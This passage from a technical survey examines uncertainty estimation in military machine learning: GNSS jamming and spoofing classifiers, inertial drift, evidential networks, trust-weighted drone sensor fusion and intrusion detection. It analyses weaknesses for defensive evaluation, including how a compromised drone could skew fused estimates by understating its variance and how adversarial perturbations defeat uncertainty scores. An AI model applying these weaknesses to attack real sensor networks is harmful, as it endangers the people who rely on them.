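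A common way to achieve that is to train on triplets: a snapshot a, another snapshot p of the same class, and a snapshot n of a different class. Ott and colleagues added a fourth, s, from a class that is easy to confuse with one of the others. Training then aims for

d(a, p) + α₁ < d(a, s) and d(a, s) + α₂ < d(a, n)

where d is the distance between two points and α₁ and α₂ are margins. The same class should be nearest, the look-alike further away, and the clearly different class furthest.

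To choose which classes supply the look-alikes, the team trained an ensemble of ten networks and split the ensemble's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, using variances instead of entropies. For a single class, the epistemic part is the variance of the probability across the ten networks. The team took look-alikes from the pairs of classes where the epistemic part was highest. Many of the pairs make sense. For instance, chirps were paired with other chirps, and quiet snapshots without interference were paired with tones and pulses.

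The method reached an accuracy of 97.66%, but that figure means little with so few jammers in the data. A system that always reported no interference would be right 99.87% of the time about whether interference was present. The method's recall was 0.929, so it found most of the interference, but its precision was 0.151, so only about 15% of its reports of interference were correct. The test set was a fifth of the data, so it contained about 50 snapshots with interference and only two or so in each of the smallest classes.

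It is hard to say how much the uncertainty contributed. The team's main measure was the F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. The basic classifier scored 0.363, training with triplets raised this to 0.424, and adding the look-alikes raised it to 0.431. Most of the gain therefore came from triplet training, which doesn't use uncertainty. The last 0.007 includes the effect of having a fourth snapshot, and the study didn't test look-alikes chosen at random. A different design, trained further on additional data, reached 0.520.

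This method uses uncertainty to guide training, but the finished system outputs only the nearest class, with no measure of doubt to warn the user. Ott and colleagues found that the network more often confused classes that had higher uncertainty, so a warning based on uncertainty might be possible. They didn't set a threshold for one or count how many wrong labels it would catch.

### Uncertainty as an output

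A second Fraunhofer study, with the arms manufacturer Diehl Defence, comes closer to that. Heublein, Feigl and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating ML Robustness in GNSS Interference Classification, Characterization & Localization*, recorded 42,592 snapshots in a large hall, with a signal generator at one end, an antenna at the other and absorbing walls in between. An ensemble of ten networks classified six types of interference and estimated the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty of its predictions. It was 99.88% accurate when the test signals had the same bandwidths as the training signals, and 96.15% accurate when the bandwidths differed. Accuracy in classifying the jammer's power fell much further, from 86% to 56%.

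Epistemic uncertainty was higher for four signal types that look alike: chirps, frequency hopping, modulated signals and pulses. That is useful to an operator, but it isn't a sign that the signals were unfamiliar, because the network had trained on all four. If two types look the same in a 10-microsecond snapshot, the uncertainty between them should count as aleatoric.

Uncertainty can also help find the jammer. *Bayesian Jammer Localization with a Hybrid CNN and Path-Loss Mixture of Experts* (2025) estimates the jammer's position and a map of its signal strength, with uncertainty for the map. The uncertainty is highest near the jammer and in streets between tall buildings, where signal strength is hardest to extrapolate. A search team could use this uncertainty to decide where to measure next.

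### New jammers and several at once

Marata and colleagues say that existing classifiers cannot generalise to types of interference they have not trained on. Researchers have made more progress on the narrower problem of recognising known types in new combinations. In *SPOC-Net*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on recordings that each contained one of five basic types, and on computer-generated mixtures of those recordings. They tested it on 14,220 recordings that each contained two or three types.

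SPOC-Net correctly identified the complete set of jammers in 80.69% of the recordings. For combinations absent from its training, it did so in 80.89%, compared with 62.12% for the best of six other networks. Performance depended heavily on the jammers' combined power. At 15 dB below the noise, the network identified 82.65% of the two-jammer mixtures but only 11.60% of the three-jammer ones. It was more likely to miss a jammer than to report one that was absent, so a receiver relying on it might suppress the strongest jammer and leave another untouched.

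The study reports accuracy but no measure of uncertainty, and it excludes unknown types of jammer. SPOC-Net can only output one of 16 permitted combinations, so it would classify a new jammer as some combination of the five types it was trained on.

Many of these classifiers work on spectrograms, which record a signal's power but discard its phase, and an enemy could exploit that. *JSR-GFNet* (Zeng, Shu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 21 types of jamming, some using the same modulations as ordinary communications. On a spectrogram, a jammer that uses 64-QAM looks almost exactly like filtered noise. A network given only spectrograms levelled off at about 92% accuracy however strong the jamming, while one given the raw samples approached 99.9%. The raw samples were less useful when the jamming was weak, so JSR-GFNet combines both inputs and adjusts their weights to the conditions. This paper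 too reports only accuracy.

### From the laboratory to other receivers

A classifier that does well on one receiver may do badly on another. *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification* (Heublein, Raichur and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the differences: the antenna, the recording rate, the distance to the jammer, the jamming device, the satellites overhead, and reflections from walls and vehicles.

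In *Real-time Pre-Correlation GNSS Interference Classification with Lightweight Learned Algorithms*, Soner, Aksoy and Halaçlı (2026) trained a small decision-tree classifier on simulated signals that closely matched their company's own hardware. It was 79.46% accurate on simulated signals and 79.92% accurate on 259 recordings from that hardware, but only 59.12% accurate on recordings from the Fraunhofer hall. The Fraunhofer recordings had weaker jammers and an eighth as many samples each, so the change of receiver isn't the only cause of the drop. These results are again accuracies, so they don't show whether the classifier became less confident as it became less accurate.

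JaGNet, built by Kesić and colleagues, uses information that any ordinary receiver reports, such as each satellite's direction and signal strength. Because it doesn't use the raw signal, it avoids some of the differences in hardware. The team trained it in the laboratory and tested it on recordings from Jammertest 2024, an open-air trial in Norway where the organisers jam and spoof real receivers. The table shows the percentage of ten-second windows in which each method reported jamming, grouped by how far the satellite signals had weakened.

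| Method | No jamming | 3–6 dB weaker | 6–10 dB weaker | At least 10 dB weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JaGNet | 0% | 23.2% | 65.4% | 97.7% |
| Fixed threshold on signal strength | 0% | 12.9% | 34.1% | 98.5% |
| TSMixer, a general network for time series | 60.6% | 62.6% | 66.8% | 94.2% |
| The receiver's own monitor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the laboratory, TSMixer had detected 99.8% of the jammed windows, about the same as JaGNet. In the field, it raised an alarm in most of the windows without jamming, apparently because real satellite signals were stronger and more varied than those in its training data. Laboratory tests alone would not have revealed this difference between the two models. The table also shows that a fixed threshold detects strong jamming as well as a network does. JaGNet's advantage is in moderate jamming, where the receiver may still be reporting a shifted fix. JaGNet's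 actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 5%, because only 64 windows had no jamming. On a ship's voyage to Antarctica, it flagged 1.5% of the minutes without interference.

JaGNet can also correct the shifted fix. At locations it had not trained on, it reduced the average error under jamming from 175 to 57 centimetres. But it learns the correction from recordings made at known positions, and Kesić and colleagues intend it for fixed sites and for trains and buses on regular routes. A military vehicle in unfamiliar territory would get the alarm but not a corrected position.

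### Detecting spoofing with a phone

Liu and Papadimitratos also used Jammertest 2024, but to detect spoofing. They recorded 85 journeys by driving six Android phones around the test area. Each phone compared its satellite position with one worked out from Wi-Fi, mobile networks and motion sensors. A small neural network combined this difference with properties of the satellite signals. Signals from a single spoofer tend to be strong and unusually similar, whereas those from real satellites arrive with different strengths and frequency shifts.

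Nobody had to label the recordings, because the network learned to predict the output of an older detector, which used only positions to estimate the error in each satellite fix. The phones trained together by sharing their network's weights but not their positions. The combined network had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.835 for the older detector. On journeys left out of training, the figures were 0.867 and 0.834.

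The network did not perform well on phone models missing from its training data, so changing receivers is a problem for spoofing detection too. The study also assumes that the attacker leaves Wi-Fi and mobile networks alone, which is doubtful in a war. The system uses uncertainty only as an input, in the form of the older detector's error estimate for its own position. The output, a number from 0 to 1, predicts the size of the position error on a fixed scale and shouldn't be read as the probability of an attack.

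### Navigating without satellites

After a spoofing alarm, the drone in *A Safety Constrained Control Framework* stops using GPS and relies on its inertial sensors. These receive no signals from outside, so an enemy can't jam them by radio, but their small errors accumulate. A constant accelerometer error b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the position is wrong by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten.

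Gyroscope errors start smaller but grow faster. Gyroscope drift makes the estimated tilt wrong, so part of gravity appears as sideways acceleration. The resulting position error is roughly gωt³/6, where g is gravity, ω is the drift rate and t is time. A drift of one degree an hour causes an error of 1.7 metres after one minute and about 1,700 metres after ten. Better sensors reduce all of these errors, but they may be too expensive or heavy for a small drone.

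If the alarm comes late, the filter may already have absorbed the false position's drift into its estimate of the vehicle's speed. Switching to inertial sensors then preserves that error, and a drift of 5 metres per second adds 300 metres of position error every minute. A safer design would store earlier estimates and restart from one that predates the attack, although it may be unclear when the attack began.

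A camera can slow the growth in position error. Visual odometry estimates movement by comparing successive images, so its error depends mainly on distance travelled rather than flight time. If the error were 1% of the distance, a drone would be 100 metres off after 10 kilometres. Matching the images to a stored map can remove the accumulated error, but this needs recognisable ground and reasonable visibility, so it works poorly over water or through smoke. A learned image matcher also gives the enemy another model to attack.

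The growing error also weakens the innovation test, because the filter has to increase the variance it expects. Liu and Papadimitratos note that attackers often jam a receiver first, to break its lock on the real satellites, and then start spoofing. If the filter treats the position error from the accelerometer above as one standard deviation, and gives the fix a standard deviation of 5 metres, then after one minute of jamming the 99% test would accept a false position up to 57 metres from the predicted one along one coordinate. After ten minutes it would accept one 5.5 kilometres away. A drone that has flown that long without satellites needs some other check, such as a landmark on its map, before it accepts its first fix.

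## Networked sensors: combining reports when some are false

A drone that can't check its sensors against a map may be able to check them against other drones. Data fusion combines reports from many platforms into one picture, and several independent views can expose a false report that would look plausible on its own. But a network also spreads false reports to every platform that relies on it, and an enemy may need to capture only one member to start sending them.

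The US Army studies such networks through the Internet of Battlefield Things, a research alliance between its laboratory and several universities. *On Uncertainty and Robustness in Large-Scale Intelligent Data Fusion Systems* (Marlin, Abdelzaher and colleagues, 2020) presents a framework for identifying the sources of uncertainty in data fusion, representing them and reducing their effects. *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (Army Research Laboratory, 2021) describes the conditions the framework is intended for, in which the enemy destroys platforms, disrupts communication links and infiltrates sensors to make them supply bad data, while computing power and bandwidth are scarce.

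Some of these problems are easier for the rest of the network to detect than others. When a platform is lost or its link is jammed, its reports stop. An infiltrated sensor keeps reporting on time and in the correct format, so the only sign of trouble may be that its reports conflict with others. The learned models add more uncertainty. Abdelzaher contrasts them with old radar screens, where operators knew what a dot meant. A neural network relies on subtler signals, so it may be unclear why it labels something a tank or how confident it is.

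As a remedy, Marlin and colleagues propose building the whole workflow around uncertainty, with people, conventional algorithms and learned models sharing the work so that the mission can succeed despite bad inputs. The laboratory's account of this framework gives no measurements of how well it works. It does set a goal for the individual networks, which should learn to report high confidence only when they are right. Lance Kaplan, a co-author of the paper, had already helped develop a method with that aim.

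### Evidence instead of probabilities

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) introduced the method in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, with funding from the US Army and the British Ministry of Defence. An ordinary classifier has to divide 100% probability among the classes it knows, whereas an evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, which can be zero for all of them. These amounts determine a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible ways of dividing that 100%. The distribution is spread out when there is little evidence and concentrated when there is a lot.

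For K classes with evidence e₁ to e_K, the formulas are

S = Σ (eₖ + 1), bₖ = eₖ / S, u = K / S

where bₖ is the belief in class k and u is the uncertainty. The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. The estimated probability of class k is (eₖ + 1) / S.

Suppose the classes are tank, truck and car. With no evidence, S is 3, the uncertainty is 1 and each class has a probability of 33%. With evidence (9, 0, 0), S is 12, the uncertainty is 0.25, and the probability of a tank is 10/12, or 83%.

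During training, each class adds (yₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(S + 1) to the loss, where pₖ is the estimated probability and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term penalizes inaccurate probabilities, and the second shrinks as evidence accumulates. A further penalty discourages evidence for wrong classes. It reaches full strength only after ten passes through the training data, because a strong penalty from the start could lead the network to give no evidence for any class.

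The evidential network was 99.3% accurate on handwritten digits, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary network. When Sensoy and colleagues tested it on letters instead, its predictions had higher entropy than those of the Bayesian, dropout and ensemble methods they tested. They also altered digits with a one-step attack. Dropout labelled the most digits correctly but was confident in its errors, whereas the evidential network was very uncertain about its own.

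*AI-enabled Multi-Domain Processing & Analytics for Decision Making* (Pham, 2021) presents the method as an example of the Army laboratory's work. One slide contrasts a current model, which outputs a high probability that an army is attacking, with an uncertainty-aware model, which outputs little belief in an attack and an uncertainty close to one.

### When two sensors contradict each other

The simplest way to combine evidential reports is to add up the evidence. If one sensor reports (9, 0, 0) and another reports (0, 9, 0), the total is (9, 9, 0). S rises to 21 and the uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.14, even though the sensors disagree about whether the object is a tank or a truck. This happens because the uncertainty depends only on the total amount of evidence, whether or not the reports agree.

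Conflict therefore needs a separate measure. One measure, from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence on which the method builds, multiplies one sensor's belief in a class by the other sensor's belief in a different class, then adds up the products for all such pairs. Here the only pair is tank and truck, so the conflict is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

| Sensor A | Sensor B | Total | Uncertainty | Most likely class | Conflict |
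|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0, 0) | no report | (9, 0, 0) | 0.25 | tank, 83% | – |
| (9, 0, 0) | (9, 0, 0) | (18, 0, 0) | 0.14 | tank, 90% | 0 |
| (9, 0, 0) | (0, 9, 0) | (9, 9, 0) | 0.14 | tank or truck, 48% each | 0.56 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 0) | (4.5, 4.5, 0) | (9, 9, 0) | 0.14 | tank or truck, 48% each | 0.28 |

The probabilities reveal that something is wrong in the last two rows, but they don't distinguish between them. In the third row, each sensor favours a different class, so one of them may be faulty or compromised. In the fourth, both sensors find the object ambiguous, and a closer look would be more useful than a search for an intruder. To tell these cases apart, the system has to keep the separate reports after adding them up. (The conflict measure is imperfect too, since it gives 0.28 to two identical reports.)

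Adding evidence also lets one sensor dominate the total by overstating its evidence. If the second sensor is compromised and reports (0, 900, 0), the total is (9, 900, 0), which gives a truck a probability of 99% and an uncertainty of 0.003. A similar error can occur even when no sensor is compromised, if a report reaches a platform by two routes and the platform counts it twice.

### Evidential networks under attack

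Sensoy and colleagues used a weak attack. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested the Sensoy model and three others that output Dirichlet distributions against attacks that take many small steps. The attacks aimed only to change the predicted label. The researchers measured how well uncertainty separated attacked images from clean ones, using the area under the precision–recall curve, where guessing scores 50% if half the images are attacked.

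On CIFAR-10 photographs, the evidential network scored between 42% and 48%, depending on the size of the change. Two of the other models fell to about 31% under the largest changes. This is close to the lowest possible score on an evenly split test, so these models were more certain about nearly all the attacked images than about the clean ones. One of the two, PostNet, also estimates how common similar inputs were in training. On sensor measurements from electric motors, it scored 99% at detecting the largest changes but only 37% on the smaller ones that an attacker would choose.

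Kopetzki and colleagues also attacked the uncertainty estimates directly. Before the attack, the evidential network scored 80% at telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, which it had not trained on. Altering the CIFAR-10 images lowered the score to 22%, and altering the house numbers lowered it to 35%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the changes averaged only about two grey levels.

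Training on attacked images tended to reduce one weakness while worsening another. The researchers measured the share of images that a smoothed version of each model would provably sort correctly into familiar and unfamiliar, even if the images were slightly altered. At the highest noise setting, the original evidential network's share was 13% for familiar images and 94% for unfamiliar ones. After training against attacks on its uncertainty, the figures were 1% and almost 100%, because it treated nearly everything as unfamiliar. Training with random noise gave a better balance, at 64% and 86%.

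### What the evidence total measures

Other critics doubt that the evidence total measures epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more training data should reduce, even when nobody is attacking. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that the training losses do not reward a network for reporting its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) suggests that this is because the network predicts a distribution over probabilities, but training compares this prediction with a single label. The label "tank" can show that the network favoured the wrong class, but not whether it should have reported 9 units of evidence or 90.

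Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what these networks would learn if training succeeded perfectly. For one common family of losses, the evidence for each class would equal its true probability multiplied by ν, a constant that engineers choose before training. The total evidence for any input like the training data is then ν, and the uncertainty is

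u = K / (K + ν)

With three classes and ν set to 9, the uncertainty is 0.25 whether the network trained on a thousand images or a million. Sensoy and colleagues used a different form of loss, but its target doesn't depend on the amount of training data either. Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks are detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, which explains why they can do well on such tests despite measuring uncertainty poorly. Their remedy, which takes more computation, is to train an evidential network to reproduce the uncertainty found by bootstrapping, which fits models to random resamples of the data.

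Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) also answer no to the question in their title, *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They point out that the usual tests need only relative uncertainty, because a detector works if unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones, whatever the scores are.

A ranking is enough for a single sensor, because engineers can set its alarm threshold by experiment. Adding evidence from two sensors is riskier because their units may differ. For example, engineers might train one network with ν set to 9 and another, equally accurate, with ν set to 90. If the first reports (9, 0, 0) and the second reports (0, 90, 0), the total gives a truck a probability of 89%. The second sensor outweighs the first only because engineers chose a larger ν for it before training.

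### Learning which platforms to trust

A fusion system therefore needs its own estimate of how reliable each source is. *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) develops one for drones that watch the ground with downward-facing cameras. Each drone tracks the objects it sees and sends their estimated positions and movements to its neighbours. A message about one object takes 3,448 bits, so sending ten a second takes about 35 kilobits per second, while sending ten uncompressed high-definition video frames a second would take nearly 500 megabits per second. Cryptography offers little protection against a compromised drone because the drone is already a member of the network.

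Older defences exclude any member that deviates from the consensus, which is too strict for cameras because even an uncompromised drone will sometimes miss a vehicle or report one that isn't there. Hallyburton and Pajic instead adjust trust after each report. The software on each drone works out which objects a neighbour should be able to see and compares them with the objects the neighbour reports. Matches count in the neighbour's favour and discrepancies against it. Each comparison produces a value v between 0 and 1, and a confidence c in that value.

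Trust in a neighbour takes the form of a Beta distribution, which is a Dirichlet distribution with only two classes, here trustworthy and untrustworthy. Each comparison updates its two parameters:

α ← α + c·v, β ← β + c·(1 − v)

The average trust is α / (α + β), and the distribution narrows as evidence accumulates. The software estimates trust in each tracked object the same way, alternating between drones and objects. An object gains trust when trusted drones report it, and a drone gains trust when it reports trusted objects.

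Suppose α and β both start at 1 and every comparison has a confidence of 0.8. After 100 perfect matches, which take ten seconds at ten messages a second, α is 81 and trust is 99%. If an enemy then takes over the drone and every comparison fails, trust takes another ten seconds to fall to 50%. It would take longer if the drone had a longer good record. Hallyburton and Pajic therefore give bad reports extra weight. With a weight of five, trust would fall to 50% in two seconds.

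Weighting failures more heavily also penalises honest mistakes. If a drone's reports match a fraction m of the time and failures count w times as much, trust in it eventually settles at m / (m + w(1 − m)). With a weight of five, trust settles at 79% for a drone that matches 95% of the time, but at 44% for one that matches 80% of the time. An enemy could therefore make an honest drone's neighbours distrust it by blinding its camera with smoke.

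### Weighting the reports

When several drones report the same object, the system weights each report by the average trust in its sender and by its stated precision. For a position along a road, the combined estimate is

x = Σ (wᵢ xᵢ / σᵢ²) / Σ (wᵢ / σᵢ²)

where xᵢ is the position that drone i reports, σᵢ its stated standard deviation and wᵢ the trust in it. Suppose two honest drones place a vehicle at 100 and 102 metres and a compromised one places it at 110, all with standard deviations of 5 metres. With equal trust, the estimate is 104 metres. With trust of 0.9 in each honest drone and 0.1 in the compromised one, it is 101.5, close to the honest average of 101.

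But the compromised drone also supplies its own standard deviation. If it gives 0.5 metres instead of 5, its report gets 100 times as much weight and the estimate moves to 108.6 metres. The combined standard deviation, which the system computes from the same weights, falls from 5 metres to 2. The system therefore reports less uncertainty about a worse estimate, even though it has correctly identified the drone as untrustworthy. The published algorithm doesn't limit the precision a drone may state, and the experiments didn't test this attack. Engineers could prevent it by setting a minimum standard deviation for each type of sensor.

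### Fifty simulated drones

Hallyburton and Pajic tested their method on 50 drones flying over a simulated city. In one case study, 25 drones shared data and the attacker made some of them report objects that didn't exist. Precision, the share of reported objects that are real, dropped at first with or without the trust estimates, but with them it returned to its pre-attack level within seconds.

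The trust estimates were about 80% accurate. This figure measures how close the estimates were to the ideal values of 1 for an uncompromised drone and 0 for a compromised one, so 80% corresponds to average values such as 0.8 and 0.2. It is not the share of drones the software identified correctly. Accuracy improved as the number of drones rose from 10 to 50, because more of them could see the same ground. The software can't check a drone whose view doesn't overlap with another drone's.

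In simulated attacks on 10% to 80% of the drones, performance declined as more drones were attacked, but the system with trust estimates still did better than the one without.

The simulations left out delayed and lost messages on the assumption that data buffers can handle them. That is reasonable for brief interruptions, but not when an enemy jams the link for minutes. No new comparisons arrive during that time, so a drone that the enemy captures may rejoin the network with its good record intact. Giving older evidence less weight would reduce this risk.

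### A compromised majority

The result for 80% of drones does not show that the method can withstand a coordinated majority of compromised drones, because the attacker placed the false objects at random. Two compromised drones would rarely have reported the same false vehicle in the same place, while uncompromised drones kept reporting the same real ones. An enemy who controls several drones would more likely have them all report the same false tank.

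In a simplified version of the update, five drones watch the same ground, and three compromised ones report a tank that isn't there. All five start with a trust of 0.5, which serves as the confidence in their reports, and the tank's parameters, α and β, start at 1. The three false reports raise α to 2.5, and the two honest drones' failure to report the tank raises β to 2, so trust in the tank is 56%. The compromised drones then receive a value of 0.56 for having reported it, and the honest ones receive 0.44 for having missed it. The compromised drones' reports count for more in the next round, and if they keep agreeing on false objects, the honest pair can end up with low trust.

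Prior knowledge can reverse this by letting a verified minority outweigh an unverified majority. Suppose one of the honest drones has secure hardware and starts at 0.95, while the other four are unverified and start at 0.2. The three false reports then raise α to only 1.6, while the two honest drones raise β to 2.15, and trust in the tank falls to 43%. An enemy who captured the verified drone would gain the same advantage. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that incorrect prior information can seriously weaken detection, especially when drones are sparse.

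### Shared faults

Sensors can also agree on a false report without an enemy controlling any of them. If five sensors are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. If half of each sensor's errors come from a fault that affects all five at once, the majority is wrong at least 5% of the time. Drones that run the same recognition network share such a fault if one decoy can fool that network. A drone with a different kind of sensor might not be fooled, but its report would then disagree with the others and be trusted less.

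If satellite spoofing shifts only one drone's estimated position, that drone's reports no longer match its neighbours' and the network trusts it less, even though it is honest. If spoofing shifts every drone's estimated position by the same distance in the same direction, their reports still match, but every drone is in the wrong place on the map.

Treating drones of the same model as partly one source would make the trust estimates more cautious, but it wouldn't show which report is right. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest sending highly trusted drones to inspect objects whose trust is uncertain. A drone with a different type of sensor is a better check against a shared fault, even if its trust score is lower. Such checks reduce coverage. If every patch of ground needs three drones, the fleet can watch only a third of the area it could with one drone per patch.

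## Network intrusion detection: unknown attacks and the certainty of a classifier

Drones that share reports depend on a computer network, and an intruder who gets into it can steal data or shut down equipment as well as send false reports. A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic for signs of attack. Traditional systems compare traffic with signatures, patterns that analysts recorded from earlier attacks. Learned detectors instead train on labelled examples and classify new traffic as benign or as a known type of attack. Common types include port scanning, which probes a machine for open services, and denial of service, which floods a machine with requests until it stops responding.

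Some detectors classify flows and others classify packets. A flow record summarises one exchange between two machines in a few dozen numbers, such as its duration and the number of bytes each side sent. A packet is one unit of the data exchanged, and its payload is the content it carries. Payloads contain more detail than flow records, but encryption hides it while leaving most flow statistics visible.

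### Why a new attack can look familiar

A detector limited to known classes has to put a new attack into one of them, and if that class is "benign", the attack passes as ordinary traffic.

A detector may be very confident when it misclassifies an unknown attack. Training places boundaries between the known classes, and these boundaries extend into regions with no training examples. An input far from any boundary gets a high class probability even if it resembles nothing in the training data. Suppose a detector has learned to recognise floods mainly by their packets per second. An intruder who slowly copies files sends few packets, so the traffic falls far on the benign side of the boundary and gets a high probability of being benign.

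Open-set recognition tries to name the known classes and mark everything else as unknown, usually by checking whether an uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) warns that such scores may fail when unknown inputs closely resemble known classes. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password is an extreme case, since the traffic may be almost identical to the real user's.

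### Certainty and doubt

Researchers at the Army Cyber Institute, part of the US Military Academy at West Point, have worked on this problem for several years. Berenbeim, Cruickshank and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Classification Decision Certainty and Doubt*, proposed two scores that compare the most likely class with each alternative:

certainty = p₁ − pᵢ, doubt = 1 / (p₁ − pᵢ)

where p₁ is the probability of the most likely class and pᵢ that of the alternative. If the two are equal, certainty is zero and doubt is infinite. The smallest gap, between the first and second most likely classes, gives the certainty of the whole prediction. The table applies the formulas to three predictions and adds their entropy.

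| Benign | Port scan | Denial of service | Certainty | Doubt | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.19 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.40 | 2.5 | 1.37 |
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.16 |

The first two predictions give "benign" the same probability, but certainty and entropy rank them differently. The first has lower certainty because port scan is nearly as probable as benign, while the second has higher entropy because the remaining probability is more evenly spread. Certainty suits an analyst who has to choose between two explanations. Doubt always ranks predictions in the opposite order to certainty, so an alarm based on either would flag the same traffic.

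Both scores use only the model's own probabilities. If the third row is a new attack that the detector misclassifies as benign traffic, its certainty is still 0.97 and nothing indicates the error. Berenbeim and colleagues' paper defines the scores but doesn't test them.

### Holding out denial-of-service attacks

Wong, Berenbeim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Quantified, Robust Deep Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, tested whether a classifier's certainty could reveal new attacks. They used the public datasets CICIDS-2017, which contains five days of traffic with 14 types of attack, and UNSW-NB15, which has nine. They classified packets because a flow record is complete only after the exchange ends, which is late for an alarm. They discarded the packet headers and turned each payload into 1,500 numbers, one per byte, truncating longer payloads and padding shorter ones with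 zeros.

Wong and colleagues trained two network designs, each in an ordinary and a Bayesian version. For the Bayesian versions they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weights from the posterior instead of fitting a simpler distribution to it. The method treats a set of weights as a ball rolling over a landscape whose valleys are the weights that best explain the data. It gives the ball a random push, follows it for a while, and accepts or rejects where it ends up as the next draw. The team acknowledges that this takes far more computation than training an ordinary network.

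On known attacks, neither the ordinary fully connected network nor its Bayesian version was clearly better. In CICIDS-2017, 45% of the packets that the ordinary network labelled benign were attacks, compared with 3.5% for the Bayesian version. In UNSW-NB15, the figures were 3.9% for the ordinary network and 15.8% for the Bayesian version.

To simulate a new attack, the team trained the models without denial-of-service packets, which make up 58% of the packets in CICIDS-2017, and then tested them on those packets. Each draw of a model's weights gives a packet a certainty score, so every packet has a set of scores. The team compared this set with the scores of correctly classified packets using the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether the numbers in one set tend to be larger than those in another. The system flags a packet as unfamiliar if its scores differ from those of correctly classified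 packets in general, or if they are compatible with those of more than one class. One denial-of-service packet passed the first check, but the second flagged it because its scores were compatible with several classes, including benign traffic.

The Bayesian fully connected network flagged 89.1% of the held-out CICIDS-2017 packets at a significance level of 5%, and 86.9% at 0.1%. A significance level is the chance that one test finds a difference where there is none, not the system's false alarm rate. The second check flags a packet when the tests fail to find a difference, so a stricter level makes it more likely to flag a packet. The study doesn't report how many familiar packets the system flagged. Without that figure, the detection rates don't show whether the system can tell unfamiliar packets from familiar ones, because a system that flagged every packet would also catch all the held-out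 ones.

### Seven detectors compared

Talpini and colleagues measured false alarms on NF-ToN-IoT-v2, a dataset of 16.9 million flows from a testbed of internet-connected devices, with benign traffic and nine types of attack. They removed three, six or eight attack types from training and tested whether seven detectors could recognise the removed types as unknown.

Four of the detectors need some explanation. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data, and their disagreement serves as epistemic uncertainty. DDU estimates how common an input's internal representation was during training. EFC is a statistical model designed for recognising unknown flows. The team's own model, UC-BNN, is a Bayesian network that adds uncertainty to inputs far from the training data. It measures the distance d between an input and the centre of the training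 data in the network's last hidden layer. Beyond a threshold t, which 99.5% of validation flows fall within, it adds

δ = 2ε × (1 / (1 + e^(1 − d/t)) − ½)

where ε is the highest possible entropy. At twice the threshold distance this is 46% of the maximum, or 1.3 bits with seven known classes. An attack that stays within the threshold gets no correction.

The table gives each detector's accuracy on known classes when three classes were missing, and its average detection rate for unknown attacks across false alarm rates from 0 to 20%. A perfect detector scores 1 on the second measure, and guessing scores 0.1.

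| Detector | Accuracy on known classes | Three types unknown | Six unknown | Eight unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 91.8% | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Same network, energy score | 91.5% | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| DDU | 92.6% | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian network | 96.6% | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| UC-BNN | 96.5% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Random forest | 98.3% | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
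| EFC | 85.1% | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

Better detection of unknown attacks didn't require lower accuracy on known ones. The random forest did best on known classes and in two of the three tests on unknown ones, while UC-BNN was more consistent. Only EFC, which was built for unknown flows, was much less accurate on known classes than the ordinary network. But the accuracy column is calculated as if the detector assigned every flow to a known class. In use, wrongly marking known flows as unknown is also an error, and at a false alarm rate of 20%, which Talpini and colleagues treat as the highest acceptable, it affects one known flow in five.

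They also describe all the models as well calibrated, but they report expected calibration errors of around 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. Models this accurate could hardly be so underconfident, so the calculation probably contains a mistake. Their selective prediction test, in which the models classified only the flows they were most certain about, is more informative. As the models classified fewer flows, the accuracy of the Bayesian networks and the random forest rose steadily, but the accuracy of the ordinary networks eventually fell because some of their most confident answers were wrong.

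### Combining neural networks with decision trees

The West Point group later combined neural networks with decision trees, and calls this approach neurosymbolic because the trees can be read as if–then rules. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (Tran, Sander and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ODXU, in which a neural network compresses each 1,500-byte payload into 12 numbers and a series of decision trees classifies the result. On CICIDS-2017, ODXU was 96.9% accurate, compared with 93.4% and 93.9% for two ordinary neural networks.

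Tran and colleagues compared five measures of the classifier's uncertainty. Two were entropy and the gap between the top two probabilities, which is the same as the certainty score. The other three were metamodels, second models that learn to predict whether the classifier's answer is wrong. With false alarms held to 5%, the best metamodel caught 54% of the classifier's errors on known traffic, compared with 40% for entropy and the gap.

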